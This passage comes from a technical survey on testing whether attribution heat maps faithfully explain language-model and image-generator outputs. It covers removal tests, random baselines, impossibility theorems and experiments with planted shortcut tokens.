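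Hase and colleagues trained models on damaged text from the start, adding for each training example a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Test accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average across six text classification datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. The choice of intervention operator also mattered, but much less than this extra training. Unlike ROAR, the approach can test a single heat map for a single prediction. However, the heat map describes a model that has had the extra training, so the approach doesn't help anyone audit a model that is already in use.

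Zheng and colleagues apply a similar idea after training. In F-Fidelity, they copy the original model, train the copy further on examples with up to a fraction β of the tokens masked at random, and use that one copy to test every attribution method. Random gaps cannot leak the label. The test then removes only part of each rationale. From the s highest-scoring tokens of an input of n tokens, software picks

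$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

tokens at random and removes them, where α is the share of the rationale that the investigator would like to remove. It repeats the draw several times and averages the fall in accuracy. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a rationale of 20, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it removes five tokens at a time instead of ten, so the copy never faces more gaps than it saw in training.

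The cap makes redundancy harder to detect. If two of the 20 tokens state the same fact, randomly removing five tokens removes both only about one time in 19. Otherwise the fact remains in the input, so both tokens look nearly unimportant.

To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues took heat maps from established methods and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise. A good test should rank the maps from least to most noisy, and perfect agreement with that order would be a correlation of −1. With one attribution method on a set of small photographs, ordinary removal gave 0.81 and ROAR gave 0.99, so both ranked the maps almost backwards. F-Fidelity gave −0.60. On text, using a sentiment dataset and a set of yes/no questions, ordinary removal recovered the correct order almost perfectly, and F-Fidelity did no better. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models tolerate missing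 tokens well, and they recommend the simpler measures for such tasks.

That is encouraging for the previous section's results, but the experiment was easy. The main text results come from an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network than a modern language model, and each map contained 20 percentage points more noise than the last. A test could pass without being able to distinguish two good attribution methods.

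### Training a model for its own explanation

In August 2026 a team at Guide Labs proposed building the remedy into the original training of a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the usual substitutes for a missing token, such as zero vectors and random words, show how a model extrapolates and not what the token did. They define a faithful attribution by two conditions, always relative to a stated set of interventions:

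- Agreement means that the scores predict what the interventions do to the output, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity means that the model's training covered the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

For a candidate output token with raw score ℓ, agreement requires

$$|\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}|\le\xi$$

where Δℓ is the observed change, the term with the hat is the change that the attribution predicts, and ξ is the tolerance.

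Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and learns by restoring masked tokens. Training masks a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them, so the model learns to treat a mask token as the absence of information. The attribution score of a prompt token is the fall in ℓ when a mask token replaces it. This is leave-one-out with a replacement that the model was trained on. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used roughly two to sixteen times as much computing power in training.

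Attribution scores can disagree with the measured effects of interventions even if every altered prompt is of a familiar kind. In the earlier example of a prompt that asks for French twice, both requests get a score of zero, so the scores wrongly predict that masking both will change nothing. If the stated set of interventions contains only single-token replacements, agreement is automatic because each score is the measured effect of one such replacement. Agreement is informative only when the set includes interventions that were not used to compute the scores.

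Training masks tokens at random, but a removal test masks tokens chosen by their attribution scores. This mismatch also affects F-Fidelity and the training method of Hase and colleagues. If software masks ten tokens of a 50-token prompt at random, the chance that it masks exactly the ten most important ones is about one in ten billion. Training on random masks probably helps a model handle chosen ones too, but how much it helps needs to be measured separately.

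None of this is available for most existing models. Someone explaining a reply from Llama or Mistral has to work with the training its developers gave it, and can only choose among removal operators that may all be unfamiliar to the model.

### Unequal amounts of text

A deletion curve removes the same number of tokens for every method. Zhao and Aletras dropped this control in 2023 with Soft-NC and Soft-NS, versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order. They also hoped that making milder changes than removing whole tokens would keep the inputs closer to normal text.

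Both measures treat an attribution score s_i between 0 and 1 as a probability. For Soft-NS, software keeps the embedding of token i with probability s_i and otherwise sets it to zero. For Soft-NC it does the reverse and keeps the token with probability 1 − s_i, so that high-scoring tokens tend to disappear. It then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If D₀ is the distance after zeroing the whole input,

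$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\ D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{drop}}}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both, which reverses the *ERASER* scale for sufficiency.

The invented heat map from the first section shows this weakness. Its scores of 0.14, 0.03, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.60 have a mean of 0.20, so Soft-NS keeps one of the five tokens on average. Many plotting programs divide every score by the highest, here 0.60, so that the darkest word reaches 1. This raises the mean to 0.33, so Soft-NS always keeps "French" and keeps the other words more often. The Soft-NS score will probably improve even though the map contains the same information.

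Huang and Chan found this effect on IMDb film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132 and kept about 80 tokens per review, while integrated gradients got 0.089 and kept 18. From the Soft-NS values alone, a reader would conclude that random scores explain the model better than integrated gradients does.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each map so that the mean equals a target π:

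$$\tilde s_i=s_i^{\alpha},\qquad \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

A power below 1 raises the scores and a power above 1 lowers them, but their order stays the same. For the invented map with π = 0.5, the power is about 0.36 and the scores become 0.49, 0.28, 0.53, 0.36 and 0.83. Any other map for this prompt would also keep 2.5 tokens on average with π = 0.5. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve as π-Soft-NS or π-Soft-NC.

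They also introduced an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. In each layer, an attention weight λ_i multiplies the value vector of token i. Grad-ELLM weights each component c of that product by the slope w_c of the next token's raw score with respect to the layer's attention output, and discards negative totals:

$$H_i=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

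The method then combines the results over several layers. It uses the underlying similarities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, instead of the softmax weights. This spreads the scores over more tokens. An explanation for an IMDb review takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time.

The IMDb results from an earlier version of the paper show what the correction does:

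| Source of scores | Tokens kept, uncorrected | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS | π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 | 0.430 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 | 0.422 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 | 0.293 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 | 0.271 |

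The corrected values are higher overall because they average over many settings of π, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Attention benefits most from the correction, moving from fifth on Soft-NS to third. But the random scores stay second on both corrected measures, so unequal amounts of text cannot have been the only reason they did well.

The revised paper has results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over five datasets that include two with open-ended text:

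| Source of scores | π-Soft-NS | π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Saliency | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Input times gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |

Here the random scores come last on π-Soft-NS, as expected, but still beat three established methods on π-Soft-NC. In the earlier version, random scores ranked first on π-Soft-NC with the smaller Mistral model. Huang and Chan suggested that Mistral spreads its reliance over many words. The damage itself may also explain the result. Random scores scatter zeroed vectors across the prompt, which may disturb the model more than removing a few related words, whatever those words mean.

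Another of their experiments gives some support to this second explanation. They stored the attention weights from the original prompt and reused them for the altered prompts, so that zeroed tokens could no longer change where the model attends. Random scores then came last on π-Soft-NS for both Llama and Mistral, and beat only one method on π-Soft-NC for each model. Reusing the weights makes the test less like ordinary use, though, because the model would normally redirect its attention when words are missing.

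The correction also has technical limits. A score of zero stays zero under any positive power, so a map with 70% of its tokens at zero cannot have a mean above 0.3. Soft-NC can also exceed 1, since zeroing part of the input sometimes changes the output more than zeroing all of it. On one set of yes/no questions, the earlier version gave the random scores a π-Soft-NC of 2.38 with Llama. A value that large can dominate an average over datasets.

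Grad-ELLM's lead calls for some caution. For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers to combine that scored best, while nearly all the competing methods ran with default settings. Grad-ELLM was not the best method for either model on ordinary deletion and insertion curves, which depend only on the order of the tokens. Huang and Chan attribute this to its dense maps, in which a little noise can easily swap two tokens in the ranking.

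### Comparison with random words

In the previous section's example, deleting "French" gave a comprehensiveness of 0.85. That would be much less impressive if deleting "report" gave 0.80. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make this comparison part of the test. For every input, they draw 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the rationale. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the rationale beats, and a random rationale would get roughly 50%.

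The test measures sufficiency by keeping the rationale, removing or replacing everything else, and computing how much of the model's score for its original answer remains. This retention is scaled like the log-likelihood measure in the previous section, with 1 for the full input and 0 for an empty one. The empty input keeps the instruction and omits only the text to be classified.

One example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives it a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text, and the attention weights are highest on "gorgeous" and "seductive". Two operators keep these two words and change the rest. Deletion removes the other words. Replacement, called retrieval infill, fills their positions with tokens from other examples in the dataset, excluding a list of words that would suggest a label.

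| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining text | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% "faithful", 55–60% "weakly faithful", 50–55% "near random", and anything lower "anti-faithful". They label the 68% win rate in this example "weakly faithful", although it is "faithful" by their scale.

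A single input provides little evidence. If a rationale beats 46 of 50 random sets, the p-value is 5/51, or 0.098, so a random rationale would do at least this well about one time in ten. A five-word phrase also has only ten possible pairs of words, so the 50 random sets include many repeats. The method becomes useful when investigators average the win rate over many inputs.

Basu and Chakraborty compared attributions with random words for seven language models on four English tasks: sentiment of short reviews, sentiment of long reviews, the logical relation between two sentences, and the topic of news stories. They used 500 examples per task, marked the top 20% of tokens as the rationale, and tested both attention weights and gradients. Under deletion, the attribution did worse than random words, with a win rate below 50%, in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Fourteen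 of the 18 used gradients, which in several examples gave the highest score to an opening "a" and ignored the adjectives.

Only 18 of the 56 win rates fell below 50%, whereas about half would have done so if all the attributions had been pure noise. Nine of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, and the published confidence intervals for other combinations extend from about 2 to 5.5 points on either side, so some of the nine may not differ from chance. Others are clear failures, such as gradients for GPT-2 on sentence pairs, with a win rate of 29.5%. The result therefore rules out the assumption that a standard attribution method will beat random words on any given model and task. The noise experiment of Zheng and colleagues depends on that assumption, since adding noise makes a map worse only if the map was already better than noise.

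The choice of removal operator could change which attribution method appeared more faithful. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement, while the win rate for gradients barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Attention's 44-point difference was the largest among the 28 combinations that used attention, and the next largest was 23 points. In five of the 28, switching operators moved the win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence. Replacement tended to give lower win rates on short texts and higher ones on long reviews, possibly because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves very little that resembles a review.

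Neither operator gives the true answer. "Gorgeous a seductive an" has a normal length but is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive", and the new words may carry evidence of their own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two operators and treating the gap between them as uncertainty about the attribution. Agreement between operators is more reassuring when both are reasonable for the model. When they masked tokens for GPT-2, which was not trained with masks, the win rate for attention on short reviews fell from 59.8% to about 13% with either of two mask symbols. Those two operators probably agree closely because both break the input in the same way. GPT-2's win rate for attention also varied with the wording of the instruction, from 43.4% to 72.7% across five versions of the sentiment prompt.

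Random baselines can also change how a high score should be interpreted. In a separate comparison, Basu and Chakraborty removed whole steps from the written reasoning of larger models. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95, but the win rate against random removal was 19%. Removing almost any steps would have changed the answer, so the high score was not evidence that the chosen steps were especially important. Across 120 combinations of model, task and measure, a comprehensiveness cut-off of 0.5 and a win-rate cut-off of 55% gave different results in 44% of cases, nearly always because the raw score was favourable and the win rate was not.

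A win rate above 50% is a weak standard. It measures how often a rationale beats random words but not by how much, and many random sets consist mainly of words like "the" and "of". Hase and colleagues used a harder baseline, random search, which tries many random rationales and keeps the one that scores best on the measure. Given the same amount of computing, only a search method they had designed for the purpose beat it consistently. LIME and integrated gradients did not. Random search directly optimises the measure used to rank it, so this result does not prove that its rationales are more faithful, but it does show that random trial and error can be enough to score well on these measures.

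Most of this evidence comes from classification by models of up to eight billion parameters, with a single label as the target. Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over all layers and left out integrated gradients for the larger models because it needed too much memory. Their 50 random sets multiply the computation needed for a test by about 50. Their empty input keeps the instruction, so the win rates cover only the words of a review or news story. They don't show whether an attribution for "Summarise the report in French" would beat chance on the word "French", which belongs to the instruction and affects a reply of many tokens.

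## What theory proves about attributions and their tests

Better controls can't settle every disagreement between attributions. Some would remain even if the investigator knew exactly how the generator worked and it handled every altered prompt properly. Two hypothetical image generators show this.

### One score per word

Both generators receive the prompt "a rainy, stormy harbour". The "either" generator draws rain if the prompt contains "rainy" or "stormy", while the "both" generator needs the two words together. The target is 1 if the picture shows rain and 0 if it does not:

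| Words left in the prompt | Neither | Only "rainy" | Only "stormy" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" generator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Both" generator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are the same as for the two-word prompts in the first section. In the "either" generator "rainy" adds 1 only if it arrives first, and in the "both" generator only if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is ½ each time. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency complete the comparison:

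| | "Either" generator | "Both" generator |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Comprehensiveness of "rainy" | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency of "rainy" | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness of the two words | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency of the two words | 0 | 0 |

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. In the "either" generator, "rainy" alone is enough for rain but not necessary, so it gets the best possible sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness. These results are reversed in the "both" generator, where the word is necessary but not enough. A rationale containing both words gets perfect scores with each generator, so its scores do not distinguish the generators.

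Shapley values don't show this difference either. They would also be ½ and ½ for a third generator in which each word raises the probability of rain by ½. Leave-one-out separates "either" from "both", but the two zeros it gives for "either" would also fit a generator that draws rain whatever the prompt. On longer prompts, it can miss such differences too. If "wet" is added to the prompt, a generator that needs any one of the three words and a generator that needs any two both get three zeros, because deleting a single word never stops the rain.

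The general problem is one of counting. A prompt of m words has 2^m versions with words deleted, and an attribution has only m scores. Any method that computes its scores as weighted sums of the target's values, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do, must give the same scores to some generators that behave differently. For two words, the missing information is their interaction:

$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{rainy})-v(\text{stormy})+v(\text{neither})$$

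This score is −1 for the "either" generator, +1 for the "both" generator and 0 for the third. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a way to find such scores for sets of words in a language model's prompt. It avoids testing every set by relying on the observation that sets with a strong joint effect usually contain smaller sets that also matter.

Two scores also cannot predict the effect of every deletion. In the "both" generator, deleting "rainy", deleting "stormy" and deleting the pair each lower the target by 1. To predict all three effects, each score would have to equal 1 and their sum would also have to equal 1, which is impossible. For any choice of scores, the absolute errors for the three deletions total at least 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives lower bounds of this kind for longer products and conjectures that the total error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The average error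 per test need not grow, because the number of possible tests doubles with each input. In the paper's fitted curve for inserting words when the target is a sum of two products, the bound on the total error grows by only about 22% per input, so the bound on the average error per test falls.

### The impossibility theorems

Many researchers choose an attribution method for its axioms, the properties it is guaranteed to have. Completeness, introduced earlier for integrated gradients, requires the scores to account for the whole difference between the target and its average over the baseline inputs X′:

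$$\sum_i \phi_i(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X')]$$

With a single baseline, the last term is f(x′). Linearity requires that the attribution for a model f = g + h be the sum of the attributions for g and h. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods, satisfy both axioms. Leave-one-out is not complete, since its scores for the "both" generator add up to 2 although the two words together raise the target by only 1.

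Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the two axioms together have a cost. They consider someone who sees an attribution and has to decide how the model behaves near the input, for example whether the output rises when one feature increases slightly. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering yes, and specificity the chance of correctly answering no, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for turning its scores into an answer,

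$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution also reaches 1. The theorem assumes continuous inputs and a class of models rich enough that a model's output can be changed in one region without changing it in another. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. The baseline inputs must also leave room for such changes outside the neighbourhood in question.

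The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. Both have a single feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A's output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.1 as the feature reaches 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness gives it a score of 1 in both models. A slight increase in the feature raises A's output but lowers B's. Someone who sees that score and answers "rises" with probability p is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities sum to 1. Linearity extends the argument to more features, because adding the same function of the other features to both models changes their attributions equally. For a method that averages over many baselines, one can adjust B far from the input until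 the averages match.

This worst-case result proves that the score can't rule out model B, but trained networks may rarely behave like B. An investigator with good reason to believe that a model is nearly linear between baseline and input could learn a lot from the score.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied how much such background knowledge matters in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could still be the true one, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. An explanation can therefore rule out some models and still not be informative. SHAP scores are not informative if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but they become informative if we also know that the tree is shallow. The rain example shows why a small set of possible models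 helps. Four generators of this kind draw rain for the full prompt and no rain when both words are removed. Shapley values of 1 and 0 identify the generator that responds only to "rainy", while values of ½ and ½ fit both the generator that needs either word and the one that needs both.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them. The slope at the input is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which correctly describes how each output responds to a very small change in the input. But a tiny ripple in the model can give the slope at one point almost any value. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, and that they become informative only with limits on how steep and how curved the function can be.

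A word is either in the prompt or not, so the proof with models A and B doesn't carry over directly to deletions, but the rain generators provide a discrete counterpart. Deleting "rainy" stops the rain in the "both" generator but not in the "either" generator, yet any complete method that treats interchangeable words alike gives ½ and ½ for each generator. The theorem's setting is closer to methods that follow gradients through word embeddings, which are continuous, although most points between two embeddings correspond to no word.

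One can avoid this problem by testing a specific change directly, for example by deleting "rainy" from a prompt and running the generator to see whether it still draws rain. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, because repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform more complicated attribution methods. This can take a lot of computing, because a generator with random output needs repeated runs for each prompt. About a hundred pictures are enough to estimate how often it draws rain for one prompt to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. This tests only one deletion, and people usually want a heat map because they don't yet know which deletion to test.

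### Infidelity depends on the changes one tests

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed the infidelity measure mentioned earlier, which tests whether the sizes of the scores predict changes in the target:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the investigator chooses. If x has a 1 for every word in the prompt, I has a 1 for every word the test deletes, and I⊤φ is the sum of those words' scores. Lower values are better.

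The result depends heavily on that distribution. These are the infidelities of leave-one-out scores and Shapley values in the rain example, and they happen to be the same for the "either" and "both" generators:

| Deletions in the test | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0 | 0.25 |
| The two words together | 1 | 0 |
| All three deletions, equally often | 0.33 | 0.17 |

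Leave-one-out wins the first comparison and loses the other two. More generally, Yeh and colleagues proved that several established methods are each the best possible for some choice of the input changes I. Leave-one-out is best when the test deletes one feature at a time, gradients are best when the changes are vanishingly small, and Shapley values are best when subsets of features are weighted by size in a particular way. If the test always replaces the whole input with the baseline, every complete attribution gets a perfect score. Anyone reporting low infidelity therefore needs to say which changes they tested and why those changes matter.

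### Three tests with three different winners

Two tests can also rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the tests rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They proved that every pair of tests among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness is rank-non-equivalent.

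The proof uses an input with four features, which we can think of as words. The target is 20 for the full input and 0 for an empty one. Removing just one word from the full input lowers the target by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the word. The infidelity test removes single words, and the other two tests use the two highest-scoring words as the rationale.

| Scores for the four words | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
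|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single word, yet its top two words alone bring the target only to 1 out of 20. The first word adds 12 to the target when the other three are present, but at most 1 when the last two are both missing. The model is otherwise well behaved, since adding a word never lowers the target, and dividing by 20 turns the target into a probability without changing any ranking. The example proves that reversals are possible but does not show how often they occur.

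To locate the source of such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write a test as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

where e is the explanation and s is the model's score for the output. The distribution ν determines the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs that the test uses. The assessment ℓ rates the model's response to each one, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines these ratings into one number. They put eight existing tests into this form, including these:

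| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | Squared error of the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in the score | Mean of one value |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Fall in the score, with a minus sign | Mean of one value |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets of a fixed size removed | The fall in the score, paired with the sum of the removed features' scores | Correlation |

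The table shows what changes from one test to another. A deletion curve, for example, has the same assessment as comprehensiveness and differs only in its comparisons. Tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, don't fit the formula.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these tests treat faithfulness as accuracy about the model but check different claims. Marking "rainy" as important could mean that the rain depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce rain. In the "either" generator, the word is enough to produce rain, but the rain doesn't depend on it. Since a heat map can be read either way, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test has to be justified by the map's intended use.

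They apply this to credit in the United States, where a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

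Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve has the opposite weakness. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, neither gets any credit, as with the "either" generator. Shanklin and colleagues give good reasons to compare applicants with a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant did not qualify, but they leave open how to treat interactions. Their framework therefore makes the choice of test visible but doesn't always determine which test to use, so a lender could still pick the one that favours its preferred explanation. Requiring the lender to state and justify the test before it sees the results would make this harder.

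### Different questions or unreliable measurements

Others draw a harsher conclusion from the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who found some of these metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and cite Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible goal for networks that process graphs.

Both views can be right about different cases. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree about "rainy" because they measure different things. Both results are correct, and more careful measurement would not make them agree. But a measurement is unreliable for a claim if its result changes with a detail that should be irrelevant to that claim. A likely example is the win rate for GPT-2's attention weights in the previous section, which varied widely with the wording of the instruction. Treating each wording as a separate specification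 would excuse almost any result.

The choice of removal operator is harder to classify. Deleting a word and replacing it can address different questions, since a user might do either, or they can be two imperfect ways to remove the word's information. Shanklin and colleagues accept that either reading can be right, depending on the setting. An investigator can apply this distinction by listing in advance what should not affect the answer, such as the random seed or the particular replacement words, and checking whether the ranking holds when they change.

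### From one number to a text or an image

All these proofs concern a function that returns one number, but a generator returns text or an image. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the term scalarizer for a function that turns an output into a number, such as the log-likelihood, similarity and entailment measures described earlier. Applying a scalarizer to the generator's output gives a numerical function of the prompt, so the counting argument and the reversals between tests still apply. The proofs don't cover how to choose the scalarizer, and that choice can create or remove an interaction.

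Suppose the probability of a response is 0.01 without two key words, 0.1 with either one and 1 with both. On this scale the generator behaves much like one that needs both words, with leave-one-out scores of 0.9 each and Shapley values of about 0.5. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the values are −2, −1, −1 and 0. Each word then adds 1 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction and leave-one-out and Shapley agree. For a single prompt, comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank rationales in the same order on both scales, because the logarithm preserves order. The ranking can change between scales for infidelity, or when scores are averaged over many prompts.

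Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that Shapley values lose their guarantee of completeness if outputs are random and the software draws a new one each time it needs the same altered prompt. With two words, "rainy" and "stormy", the calculation uses the output for "rainy" alone twice, once as the result of adding "rainy" and once as the starting point for adding "stormy". These terms should cancel, but if the generator draws rain the first time and not the second, the scores add up to ½ too much. Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the first output for each altered prompt and reusing it. The stored output may still be unusual, so rerunning the whole procedure can give different scores.

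Adding different parts of an output into a single number can also hide interactions between words. For example, a generator might draw rain if the prompt contains either "rainy" or "stormy", and lightning only if it contains both. If the target counts how many of these two things appear in the picture, it is 0 with neither word, 1 with only one and 2 with both. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are then 1 for each word, and their infidelity is zero for every possible deletion, but they don't show that deleting either word removes the lightning and leaves the rain. The log-probability of a long response is also a sum over its parts, so an attribution can pass every removal test on that total and still be wrong about individual sentences.

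## Experiments in which the true cause is known

In a removal test, researchers don't know beforehand which words the attribution should mark. They can know this if they train a model so that one particular word decides its output, and check that it does. An attribution that ranks another word first is then wrong.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text classifiers. They used short film reviews (SST2), long ones (IMDb) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Into some of these texts they inserted artificial tokens that occur nowhere else, written here as #0 and #1, which set the label by one of three rules:

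- Single token: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have this meaning only if another artificial token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The new examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted just one of the two tokens into some ordinary texts, without changing their labels, so that a model could not infer the label from a single artificial token.

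They then checked that the models had learned the rule. The models were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Models trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset.

An attribution's precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear among its top scores. With k planted tokens per text and a test set D,

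$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap\mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

These are the results on the long film reviews for BERT, an early transformer model, and for an LSTM:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
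| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The length of the gradient was the best score for BERT on all three datasets, although some researchers had dismissed this simple measure because it is never negative. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the planted tokens when there were two. Small changes in settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length gave a precision between 0.34 and 0.46. On short reviews with the ordered pair, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.71 with mask tokens as the baseline and 0.14 with padding tokens. A claim that integrated gradients "works" or "fails" therefore means little without these details. Each figure comes from a single training run.

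It is also less certain which tokens the model uses for the two-token rules. A model that ignored the context token would still get 100% on texts that always contain it. The training data includes texts that contain only one of the two tokens, which makes this less likely, but neither accuracy check rules it out. Deleting one planted token at a time and measuring the model's response would show whether it uses both.

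### Answers that reveal their source

Text generators allow a version of this test without retraining. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) give a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training and check its answer. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model completes "Newport County A.F.C. is headquartered in" with "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so an attribution method should give the passage high scores. When two passages name different cities, the answer shows which passage the model used.

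Sun and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. They compared ablation (replacing one token at a time with padding), integrated gradients, the weights of one attention head in the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that contributes most to the model choosing its answer over a rival answer, then uses that head's weights as scores.

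One of Sun and colleagues' measures is the percentage of the initial uncertainty about the answer's source that a map's five highest scores remove. With a single contradicting passage, ablation typically removed about 20% and MechLight about 17%. Integrated gradients and attention removed about 9%, which surprised the researchers because both methods had done well on removal tests. With two passages, MechLight removed 25% and ablation 18%, so even the best method left most of the uncertainty.

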